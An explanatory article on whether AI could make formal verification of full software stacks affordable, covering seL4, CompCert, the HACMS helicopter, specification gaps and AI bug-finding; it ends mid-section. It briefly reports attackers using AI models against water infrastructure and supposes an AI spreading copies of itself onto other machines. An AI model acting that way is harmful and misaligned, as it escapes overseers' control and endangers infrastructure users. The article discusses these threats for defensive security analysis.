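# Whether advanced AI could make formal verification of whole software stacks affordable enough to secure systems at scale

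## What verifying a software stack means, and the claim about AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification in every execution its model allows. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s. For most of that time people had to write them by hand, which was so expensive that they used the method only for small programs whose failure would do serious damage, such as the core of an operating system. In the 2020s a number of researchers began to argue that AI would remove this limit and could help verify a whole software stack, meaning the layers that a computer runs on top of one another: firmware, operating system, compilers and libraries, and applications. A stronger version of the claim is that only highly capable AI could do the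 work.

### A small program and its proof

Suppose a server keeps a message of 100 bytes in memory and lets clients ask for a piece of it. A client sends a starting position and a length, and before the server copies anything out it calls this C function:

```c
bool allowed(uint32_t start, uint32_t len) {
    return start + len <= 100;
}
```

Both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1. The specification is that, for all values of `start` and `len`, the function returns true exactly when start + len ≤ 100, where the plus sign means ordinary addition.

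The function passes the tests that a programmer would think of first, accepting (0, 100) and (50, 50) and refusing (50, 51), but it is wrong. Addition on 32-bit numbers keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², so for a start of 50 and a length of 4,294,967,290 the computed sum is 44. The function returns true, and the server starts copying out whatever follows the message in memory. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, also came from a server that accepted a false length from a client. Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used proof system Lean, recalls in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Heartbleed survived two years of code review.

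A correct version returns `len <= 100 && start <= 100 - len`. The proof has two cases. If `len` exceeds 100, the function returns false, which is right because the true sum must also exceed 100. If `len` is at most 100, the subtraction gives a number between 0 and 100 without wrap-around, so start ≤ 100 − len holds exactly when start + len ≤ 100. This proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try. Random testing would catch the original mistake quite soon, since about one pair in 42 million triggers it. On the corrected version, random testing could only show that no failure had turned up so far.

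The proof depends on knowing that C's unsigned addition wraps around. Anyone who read the plus sign as ordinary addition would have "proved" the faulty version too. Verification therefore needs a formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each language construct or machine instruction does. The wording of the specification matters just as much. With "only when" in place of "exactly when", a function that refused every request would have satisfied it. Xavier Leroy makes the same point about compilers in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), where he notes that a useless compiler that rejects every program still counts as verified.

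A proof doesn't have to cover everything a program does. Kathleen Fisher, who led a programme on attack-resistant military software at DARPA, the US defence research agency, describes a range of guarantees in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* (2025). Type checking takes little effort and shows that a program never tries to add a number to a function. Memory safety, which JavaScript provides but C does not, means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, and is more useful against attackers. Full functional correctness, where the specification states exactly what the code must do, takes the most effort.

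### How a lower layer can defeat the proof

The proof above concerns C source code, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions before a processor can run it. The operating system loads those instructions, gives the program memory and keeps other programs out of that memory. Firmware, the code built into the device, starts the operating system, and the processor executes all of this code. A fault in any of these layers can break the guarantee even if the proof is correct.

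Take the compiler. An optimiser might wrongly turn the corrected test back into `start + len <= 100`, on the ground that the two agree in ordinary arithmetic. The running program would then contain the flaw that the proof had ruled out. Leroy's answer to this danger was CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a proof about its own translation. Write S for a source program, C for its compiled form, and "⇓ B" for "can run with observable behaviour B". The property he wants is

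S safe ⟹ (for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

where "safe" means that no run of S performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. Whatever the compiled code does, the source program could have done. Any specification of observable behaviour that someone has proved for the source therefore holds for the compiled code as well, and one proof about the compiler serves every program it translates. In CompCert "observable" covers whether a program ends, whether it goes wrong, and its inputs and outputs. It does not cover how long the program takes.

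A fault in the kernel, the part of the operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, can do the same damage. Suppose the server checks `len`, and a kernel fault then lets another program overwrite `len` before the copying starts. The proof relies on a variable keeping the value the program last gave it, which is no longer true. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, chose to verify a kernel because any fault there can undermine everything above it.

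Beneath the kernel, proofs rely on a machine model, a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices. The model usually follows the instruction set, the published interface between software and processor, which specifies what instructions do but usually not how long they take. Real machines do not always match the model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring rows, and one of those bits could belong to `len`. An attacker may also learn secrets through a side channel, a leak through timing, power use or other effects outside the specified results, even when those results are all correct.

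### The proof checker and what remains on trust

A proof about real software runs to many thousands of lines, too many for a person to check reliably. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which fills in routine steps and keeps track of what remains to be proved. A much smaller program, the proof checker, accepts the finished proof only if each of its small steps follows by a fixed rule of logic, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

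Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, whereas a checker for a system called Metamath takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof. A checker can itself contain errors, and the usual remedy is to use more than one. Isabelle can export a proof for a separate small checker to examine, and de Moura wants several independent versions of Lean's checker in different programming languages.

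Everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, although nobody has proved it, makes up the trusted computing base. Leroy lists what CompCert left there in 2009:

- the formal semantics of C and of the PowerPC processor's instructions
- the parser, the assembler and the linker, which had no proofs yet
- the tools that turned CompCert's own source into a running program
- the Coq proof assistant

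He worried least about Coq and called the semantics "perhaps the most delicate issue", because a faulty definition of C would make the theorem true of some other language. For the seL4 kernel of the same year, the list included the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, and the hardware. Items can be taken off such a list by proving them too, but Byron Cook, who leads formal methods work at Amazon Web Services, observes in the interview with Fisher that a proof of the microprocessor would still assume something about physics.

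### What the work cost by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that manages memory, threads, access rights and messages between programs and leaves nearly everything else, device drivers included, to ordinary programs outside it. Klein and colleagues described it at three levels: an abstract specification, a more detailed executable one, and the C code. They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, where "refines" means that the lower level does nothing the upper level does not allow. The two results chain together, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Under the stated assumptions the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer, and completes every call that a program makes to it.

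The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, with about 9 spent on tools, libraries and the formal treatment of C, and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype, took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years and notes that the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take only about 6 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates from the original figures that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day.

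Much of this labour went into invariants, statements about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. For example, in a list with links in both directions, each backward link must lead to the right element. This is easy to state, but the team had to prove that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel breaks it. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. Invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. The team also designed the kernel to suit the proof, which developers of ordinary software have not done. The kernel runs on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off, because proofs about parallel programs are much harder.

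Student projects and a port to another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C implementation before verification began in earnest. Verification then uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison overstates the advantage of proof a little, because the 16 were found through ordinary use and porting rather than a determined testing campaign.

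CompCert took less effort. In 2009 Leroy reported about 3 person-years of work and 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of them for the correctness proof. By 2018 the project had grown to around 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the lecture slides in Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The code CompCert produced in 2009 ran about 12 per cent slower than GCC's at its second optimisation level, so verification had not made the compiler impractical. But these projects involved small teams of specialists working on programs that rarely change, and any estimate for a full operating system based on them is very large and very uncertain.

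### Attackers with AI

For most software, buyers and makers have accepted this situation. Kleppmann's explanation is that bugs were expected to cost less than proofs, partly because users, not developers, pay for the bugs. AI is changing the expected cost of bugs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, together with other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. It also reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water infrastructure of the Monterrey area, which serves more than five million people.

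Galois works in formal methods, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and it reports both events secondhand. The Firefox figure is also a success for defenders, who found and removed those bugs. Still, it strongly suggests that a program many skilled people had examined for years held hundreds of flaws that a machine could find in weeks. An attacker needs only one such flaw, and most software has no organization like Mozilla to look for them first.

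Fisher also says that AI helps attackers at every level of skill, from beginners to states, and that the best reverse engineers she knows are shocked at how capable the tools have become. A commenter in the forum thread *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* (2022), who had worked in security for some 25 years, wrote that hired human testers given reasonable time almost always gain control of an organisation's systems. On this account, attackers are limited by their time, expertise and motivation. AI reduces the time and expertise they need.

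### The claim, premise by premise

The argument for AI-driven verification runs as follows:

1. Against attackers who can search a system thoroughly, the system is safe only if exploitable flaws are absent.
2. Only a proof can show that they are absent.
3. People cannot do the necessary work at the scale of the software in use: modelling languages and machines, rewriting programs into a form that allows proof, and writing the proofs.
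4. Sufficiently capable AI could do that work.
5. A proof checker makes the result trustworthy, even if nobody trusts the AI that produced it.

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to asserting all of this. They expect that malicious AI at or above human level will very likely find the vulnerabilities in systems that have no proof of safety. They cite seL4 as a "gargantuan effort" by humans and conclude that AI must build such systems if the world is to have many of them quickly. People would still decide on the specifications, with AI's help. Their plan also extends to hardware that runs only programs with a proof of compliance. In 2023 they acknowledged that AI still lacked some of the required abilities, but they relied on the trend in AI progress.

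Kleppmann's argument assumes much less. He predicts that proof will become cheap enough for ordinary software, which could happen even if imperfect systems were tolerably safe. In December 2025 he judged that language models were getting good at writing proofs but still needed a specialist to guide them, and he extrapolated that proof writing would be fully automated within a few years. He also expects demand for proof, because people would rather have AI prove its code correct than review the code themselves.

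De Moura wants to rebuild the stack layer by layer, beginning with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers. His main example is a version of the zlib compression library that Claude wrote in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level, for data under one gibibyte. This theorem is about a useful program but is limited, since two functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib comes from the library's ordinary tests. De Moura says zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system, but he still concludes that the barrier is now the quality of the proof tools rather than AI's capability. He therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks the work must wait for much stronger AI.

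Davidad makes the boldest claim in *flexHEG*, a talk on secure hardware, where he says that in software, when attack and defence both reach their limit, "the defender just wins". He bases this on HACMS, the DARPA programme that Fisher led, and says the remaining work is development, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, which AI should make cheaper. He is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack.

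The user Darmani, who started the 2022 forum thread on this question, called unhackable systems "very possible" and named seL4 among his examples, but conceded that none of them guarantees anything against Rowhammer. One commenter expected future code-writing models to supply proofs along with their code, which would lower the cost. Another accepted the value of proof but called "unhackable" an oversell. This commenter added that a very capable attacker will target whatever nobody has hardened, so defenders would have to finish everything before such an attacker appears. If that is right, speed matters as much as cost and decades of human work would be too slow, which bears on the word "only" in the claim.

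It is debatable whether a system must be flawless to be safe. Fisher compares software security to home security, where nobody wants a door so strong that losing the key means buying a new house. She says current software has its doors and windows open, and that closing and locking them would already be a large gain. Someone who agrees with her can support AI-assisted verification of the most exposed components without being persuaded that the whole stack should be verified. Those who favour verifying the whole stack reply that her comparison assumes burglars of ordinary ability, and that the attackers software faces may be more capable.

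The premise about the checker has better support, because CompCert already relied on the same arrangement. A compiler must assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. Good methods for finding an assignment are hard to prove correct, so CompCert lets unproved code propose one. A simple, proved routine then checks the assignment and stops the compilation if anything is wrong. A language model that writes proofs plays the same role as that unproved code. Kleppmann concludes that it does not matter if the model produces nonsense, since the checker will reject it and make the model try again. This is true of invalid proofs, but the checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

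Critics of the claim raise two main objections. The first is that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody may be able to write a correct specification for large, constantly changing software. The second is that today's processors and memory differ from the models the proofs rely on, so even a fully verified stack might remain open to attack until new generations of hardware replace today's chips.

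## Deciding which parts to prove and what to prove about them

Proving a whole system correct leaves the fewest gaps, but the work grows with the amount of code. It takes less work to prove only a small core that isolates the other parts from one another, and to accept flaws in those parts. DARPA took this approach with a helicopter whose mission software had 87,000 lines of C++, not counting the underlying Linux system. At the original seL4 proof's rate of half a person-day per line, proving those lines would have taken roughly 200 person-years. seL4, which served as the core, is about a tenth of that size and had already been proved.

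### The HACMS helicopter

The experiment was part of Fisher's HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter they could all use, and that vehicle experts then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. The quadcopter was just as easy to break into. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration in which hackers got in through its camera, overwrote the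 keys protecting the radio link and flew the craft back to their own base.

Each aircraft has a flight computer, which steers, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer. They first ran the old software unchanged on seL4 in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. This did not improve security, because everything an attacker might want was still in the same virtual machine. Then they split the software into partitions with narrow channels between them. They rewrote communications, cryptography and mission management to run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

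The separation relies on two theorems about seL4. Authority confinement states that no component ever gains rights beyond those in the system's access policy. Integrity states that, whatever a component does, it can change only the data that the policy lets it change. If the policy gives the camera partition only a channel for sending messages, an attacker who controls that partition can do nothing to the rest of the system except send messages.

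Most of the remaining software had no proof of correctness. The new components were written in Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety but not correct behavior. The networking component was plain C, and the helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The team also replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

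The red team had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. DARPA gave them six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter, and they did not break in. DARPA then gave them full administrator rights inside the camera partition, but they could not get out of it or disturb anything outside it. In February 2017 the team staged two attacks in flight, with people on board, and both failed. One used a compromised USB device carrying a virus meant to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the helicopter's route. In its final report, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components.

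The word "most" is needed because the designers had excluded some attacks. They assumed that anyone can jam a radio link, and that an authorised operator may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so an attacker who steals an operator's identity can do the same. Darren Cofer told Aviation Today that hackers could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera over its unprotected Wi-Fi. DARPA writes that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay stuck in their partition, but the engineers' own account is more careful, because the step from the theorems about seL4 to the security of the whole aircraft remained an informal argument.

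It is less clear how well the result applies to AI attackers. The testers were humans with six weeks, and a machine could search for far longer. If the theorems and their assumptions hold, searching longer won't find a way through the partition walls. A stronger attacker would do better to look for a false assumption, and six weeks of human work is only a modest test of the assumptions.

Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports a figure of US$18 million over four and a half years for the air-vehicle project. That money had to cover the tools as well as both aircraft. DARPA lists satellites and self-driving trucks among later uses of the approach, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

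### Whether a proved core is enough

Defence in depth is the usual reply to the demand that defenders harden everything before a very capable attacker appears. The security professional who made that demand in the 2022 forum thread thought the term had two meanings. IT departments mostly mean barriers that slow an intruder until someone can respond, and these are little use against software that works faster than the people responding. Developers may mean several barriers that would each stop an intruder outright. That helps only if the barriers share no weakness, and in ordinary systems they often share one. The thread's author had suggested SELinux, a set of extra access rules for Linux, as a second barrier. But SELinux is part of the Linux kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat it along with everything else.

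HACMS is a good answer to this complaint. Its partitions depended on seL4 and not on Linux, so full control of Linux did not let the red team reach the other partitions. But a proved kernel doesn't help when what the attacker wants is inside the unproved part. An attacker who breaks into a company's database to steal customer records doesn't need to escape from the database. A proved core therefore works well when a defender can isolate what is valuable from the vulnerable code. This is possible in a helicopter, whose camera software never needs the encryption keys, but a database has to handle the records. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges this limit and predicts diminishing returns where security depends on many trusted components or on very large ones.

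People also disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. An AI looking for any computer to run copies of itself on would ignore the helicopter, and stopping it would require nearly every machine in the world to be secure. The owner of one water plant who fears sabotage can gain a great deal from a proved core even if nobody else has one, though an attacker may still bypass the proof, for instance with a stolen password. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls verification one more layer with holes in it, mainly because of side channels, and criticises position papers that took the opposite view.

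If only part of a system will be proved, the code that handles untrusted input is a sensible place to start. DARPA blames a significant share of successful attacks on faulty parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a program's internal form. Some of this code can be cut off from outsiders, which costs less than proving it. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote access, clients who had not yet logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a signature method that was switched off by default. The maintainers' fix made about a fifth of the code unreachable before login. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* counts widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines among the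 lower-risk candidates for proof, provided there is a concrete plan for getting the verified version adopted.

### Four kinds of property

The next decision is what to prove about the chosen code. The main candidates, from easiest to hardest, are memory safety, isolation, functional correctness and secrecy, although the order depends a little on who does the work.

Memory safety is the easiest property to target because its specification is nearly the same for every program and can be written without knowing what the program is for. Languages such as Ivory and Rust enforce most of it through their type rules.

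Isolation requires a policy for each system that lists which components may read, change or send messages to which others. This policy is far shorter than a description of the software inside the components. But proving isolation takes little work only for people who build on a kernel that has already been verified. The seL4 team had to prove the kernel's functional correctness before building the isolation proofs on top of it.

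Proving functional correctness requires a new specification for almost every program, because a specification can only be reused for programs that do the same job. One line was enough to specify the `allowed` function in the previous section, but the specification for a web browser would be an enormous document, and parts of it would have to change with every release.

Secrecy is hardest because it concerns pairs of executions. Suppose a server has two clients, Alice and Mallory. Write a for Alice's data and m for everything that Mallory supplies. Alice's data stay secret from Mallory if

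for all a, a′ and m: reply(a, m) = reply(a′, m)

where "reply" means everything the server sends to Mallory. Changing Alice's data must make no difference to what Mallory receives. Memory safety can fail visibly in a single run, when the program touches the wrong address. A leak may be invisible in any single run, since Mallory's reply looks like any other string of bytes until someone compares it with the reply in a run where Alice's data were different.

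seL4 has a secrecy theorem of this kind, with stricter conditions on how the system is configured than its integrity theorem requires. It covers data that components pass openly and data that might leak through the kernel's own stored state. It leaves out timing. In the formula above, too, "reply" would have to include the moment at which each byte arrives before the statement could exclude a leak through delays.

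### A correct proof that lets an attacker in

Suppose that each client of the server from the previous section, with the corrected `allowed`, now has a private 100-byte message. Every reply is the same size so that an eavesdropper cannot tell how much a client asked for.

```c
static uint8_t out[100];        // reused for every client

void answer(const uint8_t *msg, uint32_t start, uint32_t len) {
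    if (!allowed(start, len)) { refuse(); return; }
    memcpy(out, msg + start, len);
    reply(out, 100);
}
```

The specification requires the server to refuse if start + len exceeds 100. Otherwise, the server must send 100 bytes, of which the first `len` are the requested piece of the client's own message.

The proof is short. When `allowed` returns true, start + len is at most 100, so the copy reads only inside the message and writes only inside `out`. After the copy, the first `len` bytes of `out` are the right ones. The code is therefore memory-safe and meets its specification for every possible request.

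Now Alice asks for her whole message, and the server copies it into `out`. Mallory then sends a start of 0 and a length of 0. The server copies nothing and sends Mallory the contents of `out`, which are still Alice's 100 bytes. The specification doesn't restrict the bytes after position `len`, so a correct implementation may put anything there, including someone else's secret. The kernel's isolation does not prevent this, because one program serves both clients.

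There are at least three remedies. The author of the specification could add a clause that the remaining bytes are zero. Someone could try to prove the secrecy formula and discover that the proof fails. Or the designer could run a separate copy of the program for each client and use a proved kernel to keep the copies apart, as the HACMS engineers did with their partitions. Isolation doesn't require anyone to have noticed the gap in the specification, which is a strong argument for it.

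Published cases follow a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes using Claude to fuzz the verified Lean version of zlib, that is, to run it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The application code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, an encouraging result for verification. The fuzzing still found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

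Sometimes the specification itself is wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found two such errors in libcrux, a library of verified cryptography from the company Cryspen. The errors are in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. Symbolic Software also claims to have found a gap in a correctness proof that Cryspen had documented as complete. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two firms were already quarreling publicly, so Symbolic Software's tone deserves some skepticism, but anyone can check its claims against the code. If the claims are right, experts made mistakes in formalizing a published cryptographic standard, which is about as well specified as software gets.

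Toby Murray, first author on seL4's secrecy proof, and van Oorschot raised more general doubts in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018). They asked how much assurance such proofs give the software's users, and at what cost, and found that the formal methods literature had not examined some of these questions.

### What old software is supposed to do

Verifying existing software also requires finding out what it is meant to do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an August 2026 forum post, advised philanthropists on how to pay for verification before AI-driven attacks become common. The post called it foolish to give the money to a few engineers and have AI agents produce verified replacements for popular open-source programs. It argues that the requirements of old software are scattered through emails, bug reports and tweets, so reading the code will not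 show an agent what people meant the software to do. Even the operators may not know everything their software does.

Anthropic's study of the 25 projects provides decent evidence for this. It found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted even though no documentation explained how they should behave. In one program, a setting required clients to identify themselves with certificates, but another setting, meant only to postpone that check, turned it off. Nobody noticed the conflict for more than two decades.

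Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) shows a similar limit. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos had reported in open-source code and confirmed about 91 per cent. The reviewed cases were probably among the best, so the rate for the rest may be lower. The model was much worse at judging severity, misjudging 14 of the 27 flaws that had an official identifier and overrating 13 of those 14. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, while the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model can recognise many bugs from the code because they would be errors in any program, but their severity depends on who holds which credentials, which the code often doesn't record.

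The post overstates the difficulty in one respect, because an agent can read emails and bug reports if somebody provides them. It is harder to recover information that nobody wrote down, or to find the right answer where the written sources conflict.

Adam Chlipala, a professor at MIT who works on verified systems, replied that recovering old requirements will not matter much in the long run. His reason is that specifications of internal parts check one another. Suppose component A supplies component B, M is the specification of A, and S is the specification of the whole. The proof has two halves:

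- A satisfies M.
- B, combined with anything that satisfies M, satisfies S.

Together they show that A combined with B satisfies S, and M does not appear in that conclusion. If M is too weak, the proof about B fails, and if M requires something A does not do, the proof about A fails. A mistake in M may therefore waste effort, but it cannot make the final theorem false. The HACMS engineers worked this way at the design level, using a tool called AGREE to check that the components' contracts together implied the contract of the whole system. One requirement at the system level was that the helicopter act only on messages from ground stations with sufficient authority.

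Chlipala therefore wants the verified unit to grow until few external specifications remain. His example is a nuclear power station whose control software relies on the intuitions of engineers who retired long ago. He suggests that AI should redesign the whole station to a simpler specification about producing electricity safely, rather than reconstruct the requirements of that one program.

The logic is sound, but S still has to come from somewhere. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from Category Labs, describes a proof about its blockchain's payment rules that took four person-weeks in the proof assistant Rocq. The main property is that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its own fees when it runs. To guarantee this, the design makes each account keep a reserve, with an exception for users who want to empty their accounts. The exception complicates the design, but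 the top-level property is still one sentence long, as Chlipala would predict. However, a network that accepted no transactions would also satisfy that property. The property also leaves out the requirement that users be able to empty their accounts, so the designers had to learn of it elsewhere.

The unit also has to stop growing at some point. Hospital software exchanges data with other vendors' machines and with people, and those interfaces remain external however much of the hospital someone redesigns. Redesigning systems "in the long run" also does little against attackers who already have capable AI, since rebuilding a power station takes years. Chlipala's reply is strongest for new systems and for clusters of software under a single owner. It is less useful to the owner of an old program who has to keep it running next year, which is the post's concern.

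Another commenter thought the post made specification look harder than it is. This commenter wrote that it may be impossible to specify Linux, but it is easy to specify an inescapable sandbox, where no program inside can write to any file outside. Given a mathematical model of the machine, the commenter argued, the behaviour of Linux and the virtualisation software is an internal detail that the specification can leave out.

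HACMS is good evidence that a statement of this kind is both provable and useful. But as worded, the statement still allows a program in the sandbox to read files outside and send them over a network, or to ask a program outside to write a file on its behalf. Forbidding all communication would close these routes, but a program in such a sandbox could do very little. The helicopter's camera, for example, can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate the coordinates that the aircraft then circles, so it has to influence the flight. Isolation stops malicious camera software from rewriting the navigation program, but not from sending false coordinates. The helicopter relied on its mission manager to check the camera's data, and deciding which data to accept takes knowledge of helicopters.

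The commenter admitted that a sandbox specification is useless by itself, because a machine that runs nothing satisfies it. The proposed remedy was to also prove that the new system agrees with Linux on almost all inputs. The sandbox property would hold for every input, so an attacker would gain nothing by finding the rare inputs on which the two systems differ. Those inputs would only break some programs. Nobody would have to write down what Linux is supposed to do, because the existing code would serve as the reference. But the proposal lacks a model of the machine, and the commenter noted that nobody had released a complete, machine-readable one for any hardware in production use.

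So both replies to the post do reduce how much anyone must specify. They work best for security properties that many programs share, and the post itself recommends funding libraries of such reusable specifications. They do little for requirements specific to one program, such as the settings that nobody had documented.

### Specifications written by AI

Several companies are building AI to verify ordinary software, but, as Cade Metz of The New York Times points out, someone has to write the specification before the AI can prove anything. It is hard to tell from published benchmarks whether a model can also write the specification, because many of them measure something else. According to *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Verina, VeriBench and similar collections for Lean consist of selected single-function tasks with the specifications already written. A high score therefore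 shows that a model can write code and proofs for a given specification. The same paper examines bugs that developers of real projects had accepted and later fixed, and finds that a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the fix in cases where the project's tests could not. Because those bugs were already known, this shows the value of having the right specification, but writing it in advance is harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks of specification writing.

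Models can recover some properties from existing code. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers rules a piece of code should always satisfy, then searches for inputs that break them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. The researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, because an apparent bug may only mean that the agent inferred the wrong rule.

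Anthropic and the verification company Theorem went further and had Claude turn existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian press report, says that Claude then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. A fuzz test is a good source for a specification because a developer has already decided which function to call and with what kind of input. But most fuzz tests are designed to find crashes, so the resulting specifications are among the easier ones in the ranking above. The guarantees also cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simulated Linux environment.

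A specification can be tested before anyone tries to prove that the code meets it. The tester slightly changes a correct output and checks whether it still satisfies the specification. For the leaking server, the tester would take a reply to a request of length 1 and alter its fiftieth byte. The altered reply still satisfies the specification, which exposes the gap. A computer can run thousands of such checks, and a language model could suggest which changes to try. Specifications often leave details open on purpose, so someone who knows what the server is for has to decide whether the fiftieth byte is one of them.

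June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel safer than they are if AI also writes the specifications. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports their warning secondhand, and they sell human expertise in this field, but the worry is reasonable. If one model writes both the program and the specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof checker will accept the result. The magazine also cites Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects through its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest too, because Antithesis sells testing.

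Anthropic seems to share some of this caution in its own work. FlashProve, a prototype from its Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to check this by reading the Lean statements by hand, and the release includes an interactive viewer to help.

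## Modelling the languages and machines that software runs on

The official definition of C is an English document that is ambiguous in places and deliberately leaves some results open, and a processor is a physical chip described in a manual. Mathematics can't refer directly to either, so a proof about existing software is a proof about a model of it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes in a footnote that the best anyone can usually do is prove that a mathematical representation of the code meets the specification. If the representation is wrong, the software can fail even though the theorem is true.

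The amount of modelling depends on the program. Verifying a function that only does arithmetic requires a semantics for its language and some account of the compiler. Verifying an operating system kernel also requires a model of how processor cores share memory, when interrupts arrive, what the disk does, and what data survives a power cut.

### One C function under different models

Suppose the programmer of the message server had used C's signed integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, and tried to catch wrap-around by looking for a negative sum:

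```c
bool allowed(int start, int len) {
    if (start < 0 || len < 0) return false;
    int end = start + len;
    if (end < 0) return false;      // the sum wrapped around
    return end <= 100;
}
```

The check relies on ordinary processors giving a negative result when the sum of two non-negative numbers is too large. However, the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption `end` cannot be negative, and an optimising compiler may delete the check. If it does, the function returns true for a start of 50 and a length of 2,147,483,647, because `end` is then −2,147,483,599, which is below 100.

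Whether a proof catches the mistake depends on the model:

- Under a semantics that follows the C standard, the prover has to show that the addition never overflows. It can overflow, so the proof fails, whatever a particular compiler would have done.
- Under a semantics in which signed addition wraps around, the proof succeeds. The theorem is then about a version of C that the compiler may not implement. (GCC has an option that makes it do so.)
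- Under a model of the processor, the proof is about the instructions that the compiler produced. It succeeds if the compiler kept the check and fails if the compiler deleted it. A success does not carry over to the next compilation.

### Proving the source or proving the bytes

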